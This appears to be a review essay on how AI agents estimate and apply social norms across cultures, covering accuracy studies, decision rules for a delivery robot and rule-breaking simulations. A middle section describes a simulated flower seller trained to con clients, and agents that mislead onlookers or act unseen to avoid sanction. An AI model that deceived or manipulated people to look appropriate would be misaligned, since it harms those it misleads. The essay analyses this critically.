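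A fixed question makes the task easier because it indicates that a norm may be relevant, describes the setting, and gives the model no other goal. During a real task, such as buying a present, the agent is pursuing another goal and has to notice for itself that the item it chose would offend the recipient. As with Delphi, the verdict depends on which facts go into the description, but the agent has to choose those facts while it works.

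*Evaluating Cultural and Social Awareness of LLM Web Agents* (2024) compares the same models in an ordinary setting and as web agents, which are programs that carry out tasks on websites. With the original prompts, all six models scored lower as agents on both sets of tasks. GPT-4 fell from 94.5 to 91.1 on one set and from 93.9 to 73.5 on the other. A fine-tuned version of GPT-3.5 scored close to GPT-4 in the ordinary setting but fell furthest as an agent, from 92.7 to 63.8 and from 94.2 to 44.0.

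An agent can score lower without breaking more norms. The study's helpfulness measure, for example, also requires the agent to identify what the user needs and give valuable guidance. The study tested models from 2024, and newer ones may handle websites much better. A better comparison would test a current model on the same norm twice, first by asking about it and then by giving the model a task during which it could break the norm, and count how often it answers correctly but breaks the norm anyway.

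Long tasks would create problems even if a model applied its knowledge consistently. Suppose it judges 98 per cent of actions correctly and takes 50 actions to complete a task. If the errors are independent, the chance that it misjudges at least one action is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. Not every misjudgement would offend someone, but a model that scores nearly perfectly on single actions can still make regular mistakes over a day's work.

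### Sources of error and tested remedies

An obvious possible cause is the text that the models learn from. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* also tested four models without naming a society. Three of them gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and the fourth gave ratings closest to its estimates for Australia. When these ratings were compared with the actual survey, the United States was only between the 4th and 24th closest of the 90 societies. Three of the models therefore default to their own picture of American norms, which is not especially close to what Americans said.

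All four models also made smaller errors for more developed societies, but most or all of this link disappeared when the researchers controlled for how unusual each society's norms were and how widely its ratings varied between scenarios. The link is therefore weak evidence that the models had less text to learn from about less developed societies, though poor data about poorer countries may still be part of the problem.

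Models may also make errors because they learned from old texts. The researchers asked the models to estimate norms both now and twenty years ago in 26 societies, and compared the estimated change with the change between two surveys. The models got the direction of change right in 46 to 65 per cent of scenarios. Guessing that every behaviour had become more acceptable would have been right in 56 per cent, and only Gemini did better. This suggests that most of the models cannot separate present norms from past ones, though it does not prove that their current estimates are outdated.

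Averages over a society can also hide differences between subgroups. If half of a country rates a behaviour 2 and the other half rates it 8, a model that answers 5 matches the national average but no one's actual rating. Asking the model about a specific subgroup is an easy remedy to try, and researchers have tested several others.

| Remedy | Tested in | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ask about students, who made up most of the survey | *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* | GPT-5's correlation over societies rose from 0.28 to 0.30 |
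| Ask in the local language | The same study | Correlation over societies rose by 0.04 to 0.12 |
| Name the country where the robot works | Ng and Kasneci | τ stayed at about 0.05 |
| Also ask for step-by-step reasoning | Ng and Kasneci | τ fell to −0.08 |
| Ask for step-by-step reasoning | Wachowiak and colleagues | Correlation with people fell by 0.12 to 0.24 |
| Add examples of local preferences, with reasoning | Ng and Kasneci | τ rose to 0.32 |
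| Average several models | *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* | Little improvement |
| Average models and people | The same study | Much better than either alone |

Step-by-step reasoning helps with many problems, but it failed here. Wachowiak and colleagues suggest this is because whether an action deserves a rating of 3 or 5 depends on intuition and taste, which logical steps cannot settle. In the robot scenarios, reasoning reduced the share of results in which a model made the same choice every time from 59 to 27 per cent, but the new variation often put the countries in the wrong order.

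Prompts with examples of local preferences worked best, but the examples partly revealed the answer. Ng and Kasneci wrote them to match the Moral Machine results, for instance by mentioning that people in a country often tend to prioritise the many. Even with these examples, the share of results with the right order rose for status and age but fell from 46 to 25 per cent for choices between many people and few. To use this remedy, a designer would also need to know the local preferences already.

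Asking the models in the local language made their answers differ more between societies, but it brought those differences closer to the survey's in only two of the four models. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, yet none of the models reproduced the differences between the two countries, in English or in Arabic. Using Arabic may bring out what a model has learned about Arabic speakers in general, but the language does not identify which country the speaker lives in.

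Averaging several models does little because they make the same mistakes. If *n* estimates have the same error variance *v*, and any two errors correlate at ρ, the error variance of their average is

v · [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

In the 555-scenario study, the correlation between models' errors (ρ) averaged 0.49, so averaging four equally accurate models would leave 62 per cent of a single model's error variance. Adding more such models could not reduce it below 49 per cent. People's errors are mostly unrelated to each other, so averaging four people leaves about 25 per cent of one person's error variance. People also make different errors from models, which is why combining people's judgements with models' predictions works so well.

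Six randomly chosen Americans can together estimate the national average rating about as accurately as GPT-4.5. If one American's rating is typically 1.6 points from that average, the average of six is typically 1.6/√6 = 0.65 points away. For a country whose norms models predict badly, a designer could ask a handful of local people about the situations the robot will face most often, or those where a mistake would offend most, and use a model's estimates for the rest.

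## From a prediction to a choice of action

Bhatia points out that a social calculus model is not enough to build a robot, because a robot also has goals unrelated to social behaviour. The robot has to combine those goals with its predictions of how people will judge its actions. It can subtract predicted disapproval from the value of each action, rule out every action whose predicted disapproval is above a fixed level, or ask someone when it is too unsure.

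### Weights, limits and questions

Suppose a hotel guest has left her phone at reception and wants it back as soon as possible, but she is at a memorial service in the hotel's function room. A delivery robot can take the phone to her seat during the speeches, wait inside the door until they end, or keep the phone at reception. The table gives invented values for the benefit to the guest (*G*) and the mourners' predicted disapproval (*D*) on a scale from 0 to 10.

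| Action | *G* | *D* | *G* − 0.5*D* | *G* − *D* | Chance that *D* is above 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take it to her seat | 10 | 8 | 6.0 | 2 | 100% |
| Wait inside the door | 7 | 3 | 5.5 | 4 | 25% |
| Keep it at reception | 3 | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0% |

The disapproval score of 3 for waiting is a weighted average. The robot estimates a 75 per cent chance that the mourners would hardly mind (a disapproval of 1) and a 25 per cent chance that they would find it a serious intrusion (9).

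A robot that uses a weight picks the action with the highest *G* − *wD*, where *w* is how much benefit it would give up to avoid one point of disapproval. With a weight of 0.5, it interrupts the service. With any weight between 0.6 and 2, it waits, and with a higher one, it keeps the phone at reception. The designer has to choose *w*, because the predictions don't determine it. A large enough benefit outweighs the disapproval whatever the weight. At a weight of 1, for example, the robot interrupts if doing so is worth more than 12 points to the guest.

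Economists often describe people this way. Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, quote a formula in which a person who cooperates less than the norm requires gets

u = x − γ(c* − c)².

Here *x* is her material payoff, *c* is how much she cooperates, *c\** is how much the norm requires, and γ is how strongly she wants to follow it. Squaring the gap between *c* and *c\** penalises serious violations disproportionately. If the robot subtracts 0.1*D*² instead of *wD*, interrupting scores 3.6, waiting 4.9 and keeping the phone at reception 2.9. (For waiting, the average of *D*² over the two possibilities is 21, while the square of the average *D* is 9, so this formula also penalises uncertainty.) The robot now waits, but it would still interrupt if the benefit of interrupting were above 11.3.

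A robot with a limit of 4 first discards any action whose predicted disapproval is higher, then takes the most beneficial one left. It would wait rather than interrupt, however much the guest would benefit from the interruption. Designers may want this strictness for serious wrongs, but the robot would also wait if the guest were a surgeon and her hospital were calling about a patient. It also needs a fallback for situations where every action is over the limit. Designers must also specify whose disapproval counts. If people's judgements vary as much as they did in the American ratings of 555 scenarios, where the standard deviation was about 2 points, an action with an average disapproval of 3 would still be above 4 for about 31 per cent of people.

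A more cautious robot acts only if the chance of exceeding the limit is at most 10 per cent. Waiting fails this test, so the robot asks an usher. If nobody is available, it keeps the phone at reception. The weighted rule gives the value of an answer. At a weight of 1, the robot scores 4 without asking. If the usher says that waiting is fine, it scores 6, and if he says it isn't, the best remaining action scores 2. The average is 5, so asking is worthwhile if the delay and annoyance subtract less than one point. The cautious robot would ask even if they subtracted more.

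To ask at the right times, an agent must be able to estimate its own uncertainty. Olson proposes letting machines answer "uncertain" when asked whether an act is permissible, because failing to find a rule against an act is different from knowing that it is allowed. Language models that return a single number don't indicate this uncertainty.

An agent can combine the three methods. It might use weights for small discourtesies, limits for serious wrongs, and questions for actions whose predicted disapproval is close to a limit.

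### A seller who learns to cheat

An agent can use the same predictions to manipulate people. Bhatia observes that con artists need considerable social skill, and tests whether a simulated flower seller can learn it. The seller uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which an agent estimates how much reward it can still expect from its present state. Bhatia makes this estimate a weighted sum,

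Q(s) = Σᵢ wᵢ · fᵢ(s),

where the features *fᵢ* are social metrics and concrete beliefs, scaled from 0 to 1. They include the seller's politeness and dignity in the eyes of the crowd, the belief that the flower is a gift, and the belief that there has been a sale. After each step from state *s* to state *s′*, with reward *r*, the seller adjusts every weight:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α · [r + δ · Q(s′) − Q(s)] · fᵢ(s).

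The learning rate α sets the size of the adjustment, and δ discounts later rewards. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the seller's public dignity is 0.8 with a weight of 40, and the crowd's belief in a sale is 0.7 with a weight of 20. The estimate is then 46. If the client pays, the encounter ends with a reward of 100, which is 54 more than expected. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weight on dignity rises by 4.3 and the weight on the crowd's belief by 3.8, so the seller learns to value that belief more even though it is false.

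Bhatia trained the seller on five types of client:

- *casual* clients fear losing face and are easy prey;
- *busy* clients tend to pay to end the argument;
- *arrogant* clients do not care what the crowd thinks and may throw the flower on the ground;
- *smart* clients stay polite and dignified and still get the seller to take the flower back;
- *wealthy* clients buy or refuse at random, as if by tossing a coin.

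The clients follow fixed policies and do not learn. This is partly realistic, because a real seller practises every day, while a tourist usually meets the scam for the first time and is unsure how local people will judge her.

The rewards favour the scam. If a client simply buys the bouquet, the seller gets 0, because Bhatia attributes that sale entirely to the client. The seller loses 100 if he gives up before offering a flower as a gift, if he lets the client keep the flower, or if the client throws it down. He can gain or lose 100 when he makes a sale after a long argument or takes the flower back. Bhatia ties the gain or loss to whether the seller used his time well, but gives no exact rule.

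Training lasted 500 iterations of 200 steps each. The results are plots of the four weights settling, but the learning rate shrank during training, which helps weights settle however good or bad the strategy is. Bhatia does not report how often the trained seller made a sale, how an untrained one would have done, or which clients he cheated. The abstract's claim that the seller can find an optimal strategy therefore lacks support. Bhatia regards the variety of clients as a form of cross-validation, but the seller never faced a type that was absent from training. The experiment shows how someone could train an agent to exploit social metrics, but not how well the agent would do it.

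### Looking appropriate and respecting the norm

The seller's public dignity is his own estimate of what the crowd thinks of him. He can raise this score by behaving better or by misleading the crowd, and an agent rewarded for raising it will do whichever is easier. An agent rewarded for respecting the norm would gain nothing from misleading anyone.

Minimising the expected sanction creates the same problem. An agent can lower it by following the norm, but also by acting where nobody will notice, making the act look innocent, or choosing victims who are unlikely to complain. Avoiding notice is sometimes considerate. A passenger who takes her call outside the quiet carriage is less likely to attract a remark, and she disturbs nobody. But when a police officer takes a bribe from a driver in a back office to avoid being seen, the driver loses just as much money.

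Social calculus suggests a partial remedy. Concrete beliefs concern questions with a definite answer, so a designer can replace the crowd's belief with that answer. In the flower scam, the belief in a sale would then stay at 0 however long the seller waited, so waiting would no longer improve his standing. The agent would try to avoid the disapproval of a fully informed crowd. This would still allow harmless deception such as planning a surprise party, since the guest of honour will probably approve once she knows. The remedy would not help if a fully informed crowd approved of something wrong.

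Companies could misuse knowledge of social norms in similar ways. Reinecke, Earp and three colleagues warn in *The need for an empirical research program regarding human–AI relational norms* (2025) that a caring AI companion could get people to reveal passwords, credit card numbers or medical details, and that a system people treat as an authority could influence their political decisions. They add that preventing such misuse requires knowledge of the same norms.

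### Do norms for people fit machines?

If people judge a machine more harshly than a person for the same act, an agent that relies on norms for people will underestimate how much people will disapprove of its actions. Niszczota and Antoniou tested whether people do judge machines more harshly, using two games about dividing money. In the Dictator Game, one player decides how to split £10 with another, who has no say. A representative sample of 1,153 people in the UK rated all 11 possible splits in whole pounds. Half read that a person chose the split, and the other half read that this person had delegated the choice to a large language model.

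The possible ratings were −1 (very socially inappropriate), −1/3, 1/3 and 1 (very socially appropriate). Participants could earn a bonus by giving the most common answer in their group, so they had a reason to report what they thought others believed instead of their own opinion.

Participants rated an equal split as the most appropriate choice for both people and language models. But they rated eight of the 11 splits lower when a model had chosen them, namely all those that gave the recipient £7 or less. The differences ranged from 0.10 to 0.21. (One table gives the difference for giving nothing as 0.010, but its confidence interval and another table indicate 0.100.) Neighbouring answers are 0.67 apart, so the largest difference is equivalent to 31 per cent of participants moving down by one answer. This shift is small, but it could matter to an agent that rules out actions rated below a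 limit. If the limit were 0, a split rated 0.1 when a person chose it might be rated −0.1 when the agent chose it.

The equal split also lost 0.20, although it is not greedy, so participants may have objected partly to the delegation itself. The experiment had no group in which the first player delegated the choice to another person, so it cannot distinguish dislike of machines from dislike of delegation.

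The second experiment used the Ultimatum Game, in which the second player can reject the offer and leave both players with nothing. A representative sample of 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it would be to reject each offer when both players were people, when a language model made the offer for the first player, or when a model decided for the second player.

Participants thought it more appropriate to reject a generous offer from a model than from a person. The difference was 0.12 to 0.17 for offers of 6 or more out of 10, and there was no significant difference for offers below half. Niszczota and Antoniou suggest that people don't want a model to be too generous with the money of the person it represents. They also mention a 2025 study of actual play, in which people rejected generous offers less often when they came from an AI. That study involved repeated games, while these ratings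 concern a single game, so an agent should be cautious about predicting behaviour from the ratings.

Participants did not rate a model's rejections significantly differently from a person's. The researchers conclude that people do not object to machines enforcing fairness. But participants rated the model slightly lower, by 0.06 to 0.11, for each of the four lowest offers, and a larger study might find a real difference there. Both samples also came from rich Western countries.

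Splitting money between strangers is a very small part of social life. Reinecke and Earp argue that researchers need to study the norms for each kind of human-AI relationship separately. They build on work that describes relationships by four functions: care, transaction (keeping track of who owes what), hierarchy and mating. Americans expect a lot of care between siblings, little transaction or hierarchy, and no mating. These expectations predicted moral judgements in a new sample better than closeness or genetic relatedness did. For example, people thought it worse to refuse reasonable orders in relationships where they expected hierarchy, and worse to neglect someone's emotional needs where they expected care.

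These profiles may not carry over to machines. Friends are supposed to look after each other, but Reinecke and Earp assume that AI systems are not sentient and have no needs. A fair exchange with an AI is also hard to define, because the AI cannot benefit in the usual sense and its developer may profit instead. People may accept orders from a human manager but not from an AI manager.

To find out, Reinecke and Earp propose asking people how important it is, for example, for a human teacher or an AI teacher to encourage a student, and how the student should treat each teacher. They would then test whether the answers predict a new sample's judgements of particular acts. They recommend repeating this across cultures and over time, because people who get used to companions without needs may start to expect similarly one-sided relationships with each other. Their proposal includes no data, so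 it gives good reasons to expect differences but no estimate of their size.

### When the norm is unjust

An agent can predict judgements correctly and still do harm by following them. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* gives several examples, including slavery, which people once considered appropriate, and norms against discussing politics that hide how unpopular a regime is. It also cites research showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree. If an office assistant asked the person least likely to mind taking the minutes, it would therefore often ask a woman. Having people take turns would prevent this, but a limit on disapproval would not, because the assistant's predictions might be accurate and nobody might complain.

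Olson argues that a machine which learns all its norms from data needs luck to learn the right ones. If it believes that harming people is wrong, it would have believed the opposite after different training. Olson therefore wants the machine to distinguish what a population thinks people should do from what the machine itself should conclude. A hateful message on social media is evidence of what the population thinks, but it should not affect the machine's own conclusions. To reach those, the machine has to trace a norm back to basic moral principles. It cannot do this for a convention such as wearing a suit to a meeting, which only other people's expectations justify.

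Olson also proposes a test for this ability. Researchers would train a system on ordinary judgements, then on a second set with these reversed, including statements such as "you can harm others in a coffeeshop". The system should change its beliefs about conventions but keep its moral beliefs. Training on carefully chosen examples first would not be enough, because people could later overwhelm them with millions of bad ones. Olson describes the test in the 2022 paper but does not run it.

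Olson himself raises the objection that somebody has to choose the principles, so the machine may only be relying on its programmers' judgment instead of the public's. He replies that very abstract principles depend less on any one society, but admits that this does not fully answer the objection. Abstract principles also leave much undecided. Nearly everyone accepts that harming people is wrong, but a machine still has to work out whether asking the same woman to take the minutes every week harms her.

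### The case for deferring to local norms

Leibo and his co-authors doubt that designers could find a common core of morality to build into machines. Following the philosopher Michael Walzer, they argue that people live by the detailed morality of their own culture and feel breaches of its local rules as strongly as breaches of rules that all cultures share. Principles that offended nobody would be too general to guide much behaviour, and more detailed ones would impose one group's values on everyone else. In their view, societies hold together because norms and institutions such as courts keep disagreements under control, even if people never agree on basic values. Communities can also try out different norms and copy those that work.

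The errors of current models strengthen the case for deference. If a model captures little of how societies differ, an agent that relies on it may override a local norm because it has misunderstood that norm. Deference is also the obvious choice for conventions, such as how close to stand or when to speak.

The case for deferring to a norm is weaker when the people it harms have no say in it. The Nigerian police officers who punish colleagues for refusing bribes have a norm that settles conflicts among themselves in a way that harms drivers. An agent that deferred to it would take the officers' side. Leibo and his co-authors themselves want people who lose from a decision to stay engaged in society, which is hard if those people cannot object. An agent can also refuse to help collect bribes without trying to reform the police. Refusing requires less confidence in its own moral judgement than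 trying to change the norm would.

### Breaking a rule for a good reason

The surgeon's phone call is a case where even a reasonable norm should give way. *PAVE* (Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that decides when a simulated person should break a rule. A language model scores five things from 1 to 100: the risk of getting caught, what others are doing, what others think one should do, the benefit of breaking the rule, and the legitimacy of breaking it. Legitimacy depends on whether obeying would cause real harm, whether the violation is as small as possible, and whether there is a permitted way to achieve the same result. If the legitimacy score is below a threshold, the simulated person must obey, whatever the benefit.

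This limit applies to the reasons for a violation instead of to predicted disapproval. At the memorial service, delaying the surgeon's call might cause real harm, and the robot could keep the disturbance small by going along the side of the room. But an usher could probably take her the phone more quietly, so the robot should ask him first.

Yehia and colleagues tested the system in a simulated town with ten agents, eight of them in a café. When a fire broke out, leaving quickly meant crossing at a red light. In a second version, police officers at two other junctions told agents to hold back. In a third, two agents who were late for a meeting saw other people jaywalk. The table compares the full system to a version without the legitimacy threshold and to ordinary simulated agents. All three used GPT-4o.

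| Measure | Full system | No threshold | Ordinary agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke traffic rules to escape the fire | 81% | not reported | 12% |
| Broke unrelated rules during the fire | 2% | 21% | 31% |
| Obeyed the officers | 94% | 78% | 16% |
| Copied the jaywalkers | 4% | 39% | 58% |

Agents with the full system also went back to obeying the rules soon after escaping the fire. Thirty people rated excerpts of the agents' reasoning and behaviour, giving the full system an average of 5.78 out of 7 and the ordinary agents 3.42. Results were similar with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B and somewhat worse with GPT-4o mini.

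The middle column is the best evidence that the threshold works, because agents without it were about ten times as likely to copy the jaywalkers. The comparison with ordinary agents is less fair, because the full system received the fire's severity and distance as separate inputs. The ordinary agents rated the fire about as important as a red light, so they failed to escape mainly because they did not recognise the danger.

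Counting obedience to the officers as a success is also questionable. The agents obeyed even when they had scored breaking the rule as legitimate. If an officer had misjudged the fire, the agents would have stayed in danger. The same deference would lead a junior Nigerian policeman to collect bribes for his superiors. Yehia and colleagues acknowledge they did not test conflicting authorities or cases where people disagree about whether there is an emergency. They also wrote the rules by hand, and traffic laws are more explicit than most social norms.

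The threshold varied with personality and was lower for risk-taking characters. That makes sense for simulating people, but a hotel would presumably want all its robots to use the same threshold.

### Whose norms apply?

An agent may work for someone from one culture among people from another. Suppose an assistant working for János, the Hungarian businessman in Bhatia's example, notices at dinner that Chen has misquoted a price. It can correct Chen at the table, ask for a private word, or say nothing. The disapproval might be as follows:

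| Person | Correct him at the table | Private word | Say nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| János | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Chen | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Each of Chen's ten colleagues | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Average over all 12 people | 5.75 | 1.42 | 0.75 |
| Highest for any one person | 8 | 4 | 8 |

If the assistant minimises average disapproval, it says nothing, because ten people with little at stake outnumber János, who may pay the wrong price. If it minimises the highest disapproval, it asks for a private word. That seems better here, but it would let one very easily offended person control what the assistant does. The assistant could also weight each person's disapproval by how much the action affects them, although people from different cultures may disagree about that effect too. For example, Chen's colleagues might feel that his loss of face affects them all.

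The hosts' norms are a sensible default for manners, because the hosts have to live with the behaviour and the visitor chose to come. János's preferences should carry more weight in matters that mainly concern him, such as how much he is willing to pay. The assistant could also tell him before dinner that a public correction would embarrass Chen, and let him decide. He would then be responsible for the choice, and he may know things about Chen that no model of Chinese norms includes.

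An excuse for rudeness may not be valid in every culture. According to Bhatia, Korean rules of politeness are less likely than Western ones to excuse rudeness to someone who deserves it. An assistant that advised a tourist in Seoul to tell off someone who cheated her could therefore make her look worse than it had predicted.

The model can also apply the norms of a culture that nobody present belongs to. Models tend to default to an inaccurate version of American norms, so an assistant for János and Chen could apply those norms unless someone told it where it was.

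Leibo and his co-authors see a related problem in how companies design AI systems. Most chatbots talk like corporate customer service representatives in every setting, although a comedy writer and a kindergarten teacher need different things from them. Leibo and his co-authors would prefer many AI systems that communities can adapt to their own standards. This would work well for a single community but would not settle which community's system should speak at János's dinner.

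Developers' published guidelines deal with part of this. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the *Model Spec* the company's formal framework for model behaviour. The October 2025 version of the *Model Spec* describes human safety and human rights as paramount and sets out red-line principles, which resemble the limits that no benefit can outweigh. It also has a chain of command for prioritising and reconciling different instructions. This can determine what an assistant should do if János and his employer give it conflicting instructions. By itself, it does not determine how much Chen's colleagues should count, because they have not given the assistant any instructions.
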